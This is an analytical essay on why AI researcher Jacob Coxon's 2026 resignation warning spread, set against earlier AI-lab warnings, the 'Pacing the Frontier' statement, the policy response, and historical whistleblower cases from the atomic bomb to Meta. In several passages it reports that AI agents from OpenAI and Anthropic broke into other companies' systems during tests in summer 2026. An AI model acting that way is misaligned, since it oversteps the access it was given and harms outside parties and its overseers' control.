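Jan Leike had the most senior job of the four who left. He was OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". He therefore went public late in his dispute with the company, when public interest in the subject was still at an early stage.

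William Saunders addressed a smaller but more powerful audience. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he told a US Senate committee in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, that he had "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about highly capable AI on its own. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of the most capable models.

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other risks, and that he felt he couldn't act with enough integrity at the company.

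Coxon was more junior and did not work on safety. A former colleague quoted by Hindustan Times called him a "normal researcher" with concerns typical of the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, nearly all of it at OpenAI, before he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his thread, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also suggested that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). No single breakthrough had made him leave. In a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that things were speeding up and "not under control".

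Reports disagree slightly about the date. Nolan says Coxon posted on a Monday, while most others say Tuesday the 8th. Paddo's blog chronology in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) puts the thread on Tuesday evening in California, which would explain why Nairametrics, a Nigerian outlet, gives the 9th.

The fifth warning, a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier", came from people who mostly kept their jobs.

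| Warning | Date | Position | Employment stage | Main claim | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Leaving | Safety comes second to products | 6.1 million views |
| Saunders | 2024 | Former OpenAI employee | After leaving | OpenAI can't be trusted to decide alone | A Senate committee |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | Leaving | The world is in peril, partly from AI | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
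| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July 2026 | Staff of all ranks, including a chief executive | In post | The world may need to slow AI down and lacks the means | Over 1,300 signatures by September |
| Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Leaving | AI's builders think it could kill everyone by 2030 | Over 170 million views in about a week |

The figure for Leike comes from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By that count, Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views. The gap between Coxon and Sharma was wider. When Forlini (2026) checked on 10 September, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views in roughly the time Sharma's took to reach 1 million. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, so these figures don't measure how many people were persuaded.

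The earlier warnings also drew a weaker response from people in power. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the 2024 departures as another episode in OpenAI's boardroom quarrels. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team. Lawmakers reacted more broadly to Coxon's thread than to previous statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

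### A petition that a chief executive signed

"Pacing the Frontier" says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

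The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That copy includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It also lists Leike, as an Anthropic employee, and Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

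OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement also criticises no employer and addresses its request to the government, so signing it was mostly not dissent. An Anthropic researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with their employer, which takes little courage. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the statement is closer to joint lobbying by management and staff.

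Some signers went further than their employers. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. Both could sign the letter because it asked only for preparation.

Signing may also have felt riskier than it looks. On the first day 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, although some may have wanted only to avoid abuse online. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Official approval can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI approved too. Anthropic probably employs more people who were worried before they arrived.

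Getting so many signatures required mild wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it still played down the danger. He objected particularly to its opening, which says that AI could help create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately.

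### From the thread to the White House

Coxon's colleagues responded within hours. Joe Benton, Hubinger and Marks backed him. Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic researcher, though Hindustan Times reports that he had left the company in late August. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution", according to paddo.

Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator whose committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, called the risk "scary as hell". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House of Representatives, asked for a special session on AI. More Democrats than Republicans called for new rules, including several possible presidential candidates. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, but they demanded answers about how the company's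 AI agents had behaved that summer.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of rival companies voiced support for slowing AI development over nine hours on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, whose AI company had been conspicuously missing from the July statement, agreed an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

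President Trump did not. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

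Two weeks later Trump hosted the companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with four commitments:

- monitor models during training and use;
- have an internal team oversee those controls;
- commission independent assessments;
- have a board committee receive the results.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord adds little to what the leading companies had already promised. Still, the accord treats the risks as real, which Trump had refused to do two weeks earlier, and says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

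### How much of this was Coxon's doing

Coxon clearly won attention, but his influence on companies is harder to establish because much of the documented record predates his thread. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and Amodei had signed the July statement. On 12 September Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

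Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things convinced him: the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Coxon's resignation was not one of them. A chief executive might prefer not to credit a departing employee, but the essay appeared only four days after the resignation, which was enough time to write it but a short time to develop a new policy.

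I suspect Coxon changed when the executives spoke and how openly they agreed. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the uproar over Coxon gave the executives a good reason to say in September what they might otherwise have said later or more quietly.

Amodei's proposals also offered much less than Coxon had asked for. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay's one unilateral promise was permanent access for outside evaluators, and METR's staff had already worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI that year. The other two steps, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries and then a global arrangement, required others to agree.

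Karpf (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself, particularly when the company proposing it is currently in the lead. Coxon had made a similar complaint, that private companies were making decisions with consequences for everyone.

### What was binding by December

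None of the promises made in September were legally binding, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the 308-word accord uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines or penalties.

Several bills would go further, but most predate Coxon's thread. The Frontier Act, which House members introduced in July, would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another July bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence. The Senate bill that Cruz was helping to revise dates from 2023. Two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, the day after the thread. They cited the summer's main incident and had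 presumably begun drafting the bill earlier.

By 1 December Congress had passed none of these. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the Frontier Act's two main authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, a Republican. More than two dozen House members had joined a new caucus on AI safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for legislation.

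Some rules did bind companies by then, but Coxon can take little credit for them. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, and the legislature must have passed it before anyone had heard of him. Three state safety laws had already been enacted by 4 September, when the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from their main sponsors. The Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to testify, disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It was using existing powers to examine how the companies had contained their agents and what they had disclosed.

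Three months is too short to call this a failure. The House left for a long pre-election break the week after the thread, and Democrats won both chambers in November, so the Congress most likely to act had not yet met. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the poll combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been concerned about electricity bills and had no opinion about human extinction.

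### Why this one spread

Any explanation has to rest on something that Coxon's warning had and the others lacked. Several popular explanations fit only some of the comparisons.

The summer's incidents are a likely explanation for the stronger reaction in 2026. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests, so by September the danger looked less hypothetical. Models had also become visibly more capable, especially at hacking and mathematics. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. The incidents and breakthroughs dried the ground, and Coxon's warning happened to come next.

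This explains why Coxon did better than Leike or Sharma, who wrote before the incidents, but not why he did better than the July statement, which came out a week after the most alarming disclosure. More incidents came to light in the following weeks, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centres. Polls found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September at least 71 per cent opposed having one built locally. People who already disliked the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it. But here too, the July statement had almost the same audience as Coxon.

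According to paddo, the difference was that current staff publicly agreed, which they did not do for Leike and Sharma. But more than a thousand insiders, including people far senior to Hubinger, backed the July statement from the start.

Coxon said that AI might kill everyone, though, which the July signers had not. I think that wording deserves more credit for the reaction than it usually gets. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike complained about a company's priorities, and Sharma warned of peril from AI among other things. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the panic began when millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. A reader of all the earlier warnings could easily have missed that.

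Bluntness was not enough by itself either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. His warning was well known for years but had nothing like this effect on politicians. It came before the incidents and the backlash against data centres, and few current employees publicly backed it. The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of a plain statement about death, confirmation from current employees, and a public that had just seen AI agents misbehave. With one success and so few failures to compare, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

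Early publicity helped the thread spread. Coxon sought advice from friends and people in AI safety before he posted. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes. Advocacy groups can bring a post its first few thousand readers, but they had not brought one 170 million before, which suggests they can't do so reliably.

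Chance is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgment once enough others have visibly endorsed something. Each endorsement makes the next more likely, so a small early advantage, such as which account shares a post first, can decide whether it reaches thousands or millions. If that happened here, the same thread might have gone largely unnoticed a week earlier. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

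### Charges of conspiracy and untestable claims

Many critics thought the episode was organised. Some supporters of faster AI development described Coxon's exit as part of a plot to win regulations that favour the largest companies. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the public would know this was either an election-season stunt or a "bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written for the industry's own benefit.

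There is little evidence of a plot. Lambert, who rejects Coxon's forecasts, thinks Coxon acted in good faith and that advocates and politicians seized an opportunity that was larger than anyone had expected. People who resign with a public message normally give a newspaper the story in advance. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon told Axios he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he would not profit if talk of powerful AI raised the company's value.

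Regulatory capture is a better objection to the executives than to Coxon. AI Central argues that large companies already have the safety teams and board committees that the accord describes, so if the accord became law, smaller rivals would bear most of the cost of compliance. That could be true even if every executive sincerely fears the technology. It would also make the September promises weak evidence of Coxon's influence, since the companies may already have wanted what they promised.

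A different complaint is that nobody can test the warnings. Lambert calls estimates of annihilation useless, and says there is no proof that self-improving AI would create the dangers that researchers predict. The complaint is partly right, because extinction would leave nobody to settle the argument and ten years of survival would hardly settle it. Suppose someone is evenly split between Hubinger's view, taken as a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, and the view that the chance is practically zero. If the decade passes safely, that person should still give Hubinger's view a 47 per cent chance of having been right.

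Coxon's central claim was about what the people building AI believe, and outsiders can check that. Hubinger and Marks said it was true of them. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. Lambert suspects that working among like-minded colleagues distorts these beliefs, but he says a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, holds views like Coxon's. The beliefs may be wrong, but the public still had reason to want to know about them.

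Forlini makes a more practical criticism, that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. This is a little unfair, because he had mentioned coordination between companies and a temporary ban. But he offered no bill to support and no plan for verifying a ban, although other people had both ready.

### Whether the earlier warnings were wasted

Sharma's post drew far fewer views than Leike's had 21 months before, whereas reach should have grown if each warning had made the public more receptive to the next. Among the general public, the earlier warnings seem to have faded much as Lambert describes.

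They had more effect on people already close to the subject. Coxon told an interviewer that he had noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later forecast how AI might develop. The effect was slow and probably small. Coxon stayed in pretraining for years afterwards, even when a friend argued that the work could be dangerous, because he assumed governments would step in if necessary. Kokotajlo had become well known enough to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast while Coxon's thread was spreading.

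The July statement most clearly influenced what came later. State lawmakers used its phrase about pacing the frontier in their 4 September letter urging companies to agree on a common framework. Amodei then put the phrase in the title of his essay, and Altman repeated it within hours. When Coxon's thread created demand for a response, politicians and executives already had a named proposal, which roughly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Executives had also helped to write the proposal, which may be why it prevailed over the ban Coxon had suggested.

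Leike's case is less encouraging for anyone who objects early. He wanted OpenAI to change its priorities in 2024, and nothing that happened in 2026 could give him that. But waiting would not have served him better. He would have spent two more years at a company whose direction he opposed, and he could not have known in 2024 that the public would start listening in September 2026. Speaking early also didn't stop him from speaking again. Anthropic hired him, and when the July statement came out, he could add his name to a warning that his new employer supported.

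## Early and late objections to other technologies

The AI warnings of 2024 and 2026 are too recent for anyone to know how much harm they prevented. More time has passed since the five disputes below, which concern the atomic bomb, self-driving cars, airliners, military AI and social media. The products were at very different stages when someone objected.

| Objection | Date | Product stage | Employment stage | Objectors | What changed afterwards | How long it took |
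|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition | 11 June and 17 July 1945 | Bomb nearly ready, then just tested | In post | 7, then 70 | Nothing about how the United States used the bomb | Officials rejected the report in ten days |
| Robbie Miller's email at Uber | 13 March 2018 | Road tests, before launch | About to leave | 1 | A second person in each test car, but only after a death | About nine months |
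| Ed Pierson's warnings at Boeing | From 9 June 2018 | In service, with more aircraft on the production line | In post, then retired | 1 | A regulator's promise to investigate, after two crashes | Eighteen months |
| Google staff against Project Maven | Spring 2018 | Contract running, renewal ahead | Mostly in post | 4,000 or more | Google let the contract end and pledged not to build AI weapons | About two months |
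| Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook | Autumn 2021 | After years of use | After leaving | 1 | Hearings, then a part in lawsuits that forced product changes | Weeks, then almost five years |

Five hand-picked cases can suggest why some objections change a decision, but they can't establish how often objections succeed or whether early ones succeed more often than late ones. At least two of the cases are famous mainly because people died soon after the warning.

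### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed its staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. The briefing prompted a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later, seven scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck had finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It argued that only international control of atomic power could stop an arms race. The group also wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb before considering its use on an inhabited city, as the historian Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

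The government considered the report quickly and rejected it. Franck took it to Washington on 12 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Four days later, the Interim Committee's scientific advisers recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but accepted an obligation to use it to save American lives. Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945) reproduces their letter. On 21 June, the Interim Committee reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb.

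The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's seven-person committee, tried again the day after the first successful test. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 69 co-signers. By then Szilard did not expect to change the decision, and mainly wanted scientists to go on record with a moral objection. The petition passed through Compton to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and had long disliked Szilard. The Nuclear Museum says Groves held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and it never reached Truman.

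It is hard to see how the scientists could have objected much earlier, though their objection seems very late given that the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945. Szilard had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic research in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The scientists objected within weeks of losing that main reason for building the weapon, when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

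The Chicago scientists also had little leverage. Los Alamos was designing and assembling the bombs, so a walkout in Chicago would probably not have delayed the work. Wartime secrecy prevented the scientists from appealing to the public, who could not read the Franck Report until early 1946, and then only with some passages censored. The Franck Report correctly predicted an arms race. The objection did eventually win attention, partly through the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write the report, co-founded and which still publishes warnings about nuclear weapons.

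### Robbie Miller and Uber's self-driving cars

Robbie Miller was a manager in the group that ran Uber's self-driving road tests. On 13 March 2018, shortly before leaving for another job, he emailed the head of the programme, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers, according to Gizmodo Australia. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He blamed many of the accidents on the backup drivers Uber employed to take over when the software failed, some of whom seemed to lack proper training or vetting. One of his remedies was to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

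Five days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The operator may have been watching a television show at the time. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that Uber then halted its tests. Eight months after the crash, the company was planning to return to public roads, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car.

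Miller had proposed a precaution that Uber later adopted, and it was much cheaper than redesigning the car. A second person in the car might have been watching the road in Tempe. It is less clear that Uber refused him, because a large company may need more than five days to read a long email, check its figures and reassign its drivers. But Uber stopped its tests promptly after the death, so it could also have paused them a week earlier while it checked.

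This objection was early in the sense that the cars were not yet on sale, but the tests had already put pedestrians in danger. AI companies can also put the public at risk before release when they test their models on systems connected to the internet.

Miller could hardly have written much sooner with the same evidence, since his accident figures came from February. A shorter warning in mid-February would have had weaker figures but given Uber four more weeks to act. Because he was leaving the company, he had less to fear from Uber, but he would not be there the following month to ask what anyone had done about his email. The public learned of the email only in December, when the news site The Information published it.

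### Ed Pierson and Boeing's 737 factory

Ed Pierson gave his employer far more time. He was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing builds the 737, and had spent 30 years in the US Navy. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), he told a committee of the House of Representatives that in 2018 parts were arriving late at the factory and the number of jobs behind schedule had risen to more than ten times the normal level. The planned overtime rate more than doubled, and recorded quality problems rose by over 30 per cent. Boeing still increased production from 47 aircraft a month to 52.

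On 9 June Pierson emailed the head of the 737 programme, bypassing several levels of management, and recommended stopping the production line so that workers could finish the planes safely. He repeated the recommendation at a meeting on 18 July and pointed out that the armed forces had halted operations over less serious problems. By his account, the executive replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson retired on 1 August.

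On 29 October a nearly new 737 MAX, the latest version of the aircraft, crashed in Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. Pierson, by then outside the company, spent months contacting its leaders. He wrote to the chief executive in December and spoke three times with Boeing's general counsel in January. On 14 February 2019 another company lawyer told him that Boeing's data showed no sign of hidden quality or safety problems. He wrote to the board five days later. On 10 March, before he had received an answer, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

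Stopping the line probably would not have prevented either crash. In both, flight-control software called MCAS forced the nose down after a sensor sent it false readings. The software's design was at fault, and it would have been just as dangerous in a plane built slowly by rested workers. Pierson replies that something made the sensors fail on nearly new aircraft, and he suspects the factory. The first crash gives him only limited support. Boeing's tests confirmed a fault in that plane's original sensor, but mechanics had replaced it two days before the crash, and Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement.

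Boeing responded that Pierson had been able to take his concerns directly to the head of the programme, and that he had not given details of any particular defect. The second point has some merit, because an executive can more easily refuse to stop a production line over a general risk than over a cracked part. David Lochridge's report on OceanGate's submersible listed 26 components, whereas Pierson described conditions that make defects more likely. But Pierson had also asked for a quality and engineering review, which might have found particular defects. To his knowledge, Boeing never acted on the request. After he retired, he could no longer examine the factory's data, so he had no good way to challenge the lawyers' assurances.

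Regulators also did little with his information. The National Transportation Safety Board, which helped investigate the crashes, interviewed him in June 2019 and wrote that his concerns fell outside its role. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated his letter as a call to its safety hotline.

An earlier letter to the FAA would probably have failed too, because the agency had more alarming evidence of its own. After the first crash, it calculated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). It thought an emergency directive was enough, and did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second crash.

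Pierson got a quicker response by speaking in public. He testified on 11 December 2019 at the committee's fifth hearing on the aircraft, according to *Chairs DeFazio, Larsen Statements from Hearing titled, “The Boeing 737 MAX* (DeFazio and Larsen, 2019). The head of the FAA promised to investigate, according to *Following Whistleblower Testimony, FAA Administrator Vows to Investigate Boeing*, published by Pierson's law firm, Constantine Cannon.

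Pierson's wider concern about the factory looked stronger after January 2024, when a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers at Renton had not refitted four bolts. The FAA then capped Boeing's production. Pierson may have been right about the danger of rushed work even if it had little to do with the two crashes.

### Google and Project Maven

In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google would soon have to decide whether to renew its contract, so the employees had a date to work towards. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the number of signatures at roughly 4,000 and says several people resigned, while The Media Line's *Employees Petition Google CEO To Block Classified Military Use of AI Technology* puts it at more than 4,600.

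Google made concessions within about two months, deciding not to renew the contract and publishing a set of AI principles, which EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes as a response to the outcry. According to Data Center Dynamics, the principles ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms", among other uses. Google did not promise to stop working for the armed forces altogether.

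The concession cost Google fairly little. The contract was small for a company of its size, while losing even a few hundred of the protesters would have been expensive, especially if they included AI specialists. Gehlbach's model of exit and voice predicts that a company will give way under these conditions. The timing also made it easier to concede, because managers could let the contract run out instead of breaking it.

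However, Maven continued without Google. SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter* reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, took it over. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business during the protest, says that Google's contract excluded offensive targeting and that the programme expanded to include it under later contractors. She concludes that refusing to take part leaves the work to people who may have fewer principles. Greene had defended the contract, so she is not neutral, and the Pentagon might eventually have asked Google to widen the work too. But while the protest changed Google's decision, nothing suggests that it reduced the military's use of AI or prevented harm.

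Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons lasted about six years and eight months. On 30 January 2025, it was still on the company's list of applications it would not pursue, according to Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google removed it on 4 February, a few weeks into President Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI.

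Google employees protested again in 2026, this time unsuccessfully. In February the Pentagon barred Anthropic, which wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. More than 900 Google employees called on their company to support those limits. On 27 April more than 600 wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google could not know how the Pentagon used its AI on secret projects, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.

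Google signed a classified contract the same day. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the contract allows the use of Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract also says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts think this wording is not binding, and Google cannot veto how the government uses the system.

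The letter's arrival on the day of signing can't fully explain why it failed. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had opposed the deal inside the company before Google signed it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes appealing to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and proposing a framework of limits that the company never evaluated.

A company had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI and xAI already had classified contracts, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed what might happen to a company that insisted on conditions. The protest was also smaller than in 2018, although more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly.

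Google did withdraw that year from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It left after an internal ethics review, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, though its official reason was a lack of resources. If the review was the real reason, objections inside Google could still stop a project before it began, at least when the company could give a different reason in public.

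Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). By then the contract was six months old, and her resignation had no pending decision to influence, though it may encourage others to object before the next contract.

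Any count of successful campaigns by technology workers depends on its date and on which campaigns it includes. Maven would have counted as a clear win in 2018 but only a partial one after February 2025. Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026. SAN also describes a similar protest at Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, replied that the company would not "withdraw from the future". These three well-known disputes, with one win among them, are too small and selective a sample to give a success rate.

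### Frances Haugen, Arturo Béjar and Meta

Frances Haugen objected late, when Facebook had been open to the general public for 15 years and had owned Instagram for nine. She copied internal research before leaving her job as a product manager in 2021, then gave it to The Wall Street Journal. Some of it highlighted risks to teenagers' mental health. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied that it was "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

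The attention came within weeks and included a Senate hearing in October 2021. Her effect on legislation is harder to establish. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of what became the Online Safety Act in May 2021, so at most she influenced the details of these laws or the speed of their passage. In the United States, the Senate passed a child-safety bill in 2024, but the House let it lapse.

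State governments achieved more. Nearly every state attorney general joined an investigation that began in 2021, according to the Virginia Attorney General. Haugen's disclosures probably helped, although many of these officials had already objected that May to Facebook's plans for a children's version of Instagram. They sued the company, now called Meta, in 2023.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that jurors saw internal documents from Zuckerberg and other executives. A New Mexico jury that year examined internal reports and heard from whistleblowers who had left the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Damages in Los Angeles were $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million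 from Google, and New Mexico won judgments of more than $900 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. Meta is challenging both results.

The multistate trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 will by default be limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and accept an independent auditor. The judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta still denies wrongdoing.

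Haugen deserves only part of the credit for this. Lawyers who sue a company can demand its documents directly, so the papers jurors saw were not necessarily the ones she had copied. WTOP reports that New Mexico also relied on undercover agents who posed as children online. Her main contribution was probably to show investigators that the research existed and was worth demanding. She also provoked Zuckerberg's denial, which the states could use in a case about whether Meta had misled the public.

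Arturo Béjar contradicted that denial in court. He had worked on cyberbullying and other safety problems at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified in the Senate, he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about teenagers' bad experiences on Instagram.

Béjar and Haugen objected to the same company about similar dangers within weeks of each other, so their cases are the most closely comparable in the set. Haugen gave documents to the press and got a public reply from Zuckerberg and a round of hearings. Béjar emailed survey results to the executives, which led to no change that satisfied him. In 2023 he told his story to The Wall Street Journal and a Senate committee. The states had filed their federal lawsuit two weeks before he testified.

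His internal warning became more valuable later. NPR calls him a "linchpin witness" in the Oakland trial. He had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times and could testify to what the company's leaders knew because he had told them some of it himself. Neither an outsider nor an employee who had kept quiet could have done that. His case supports the idea that a failed early objection can strengthen a later one, though he had to wait nearly five years.

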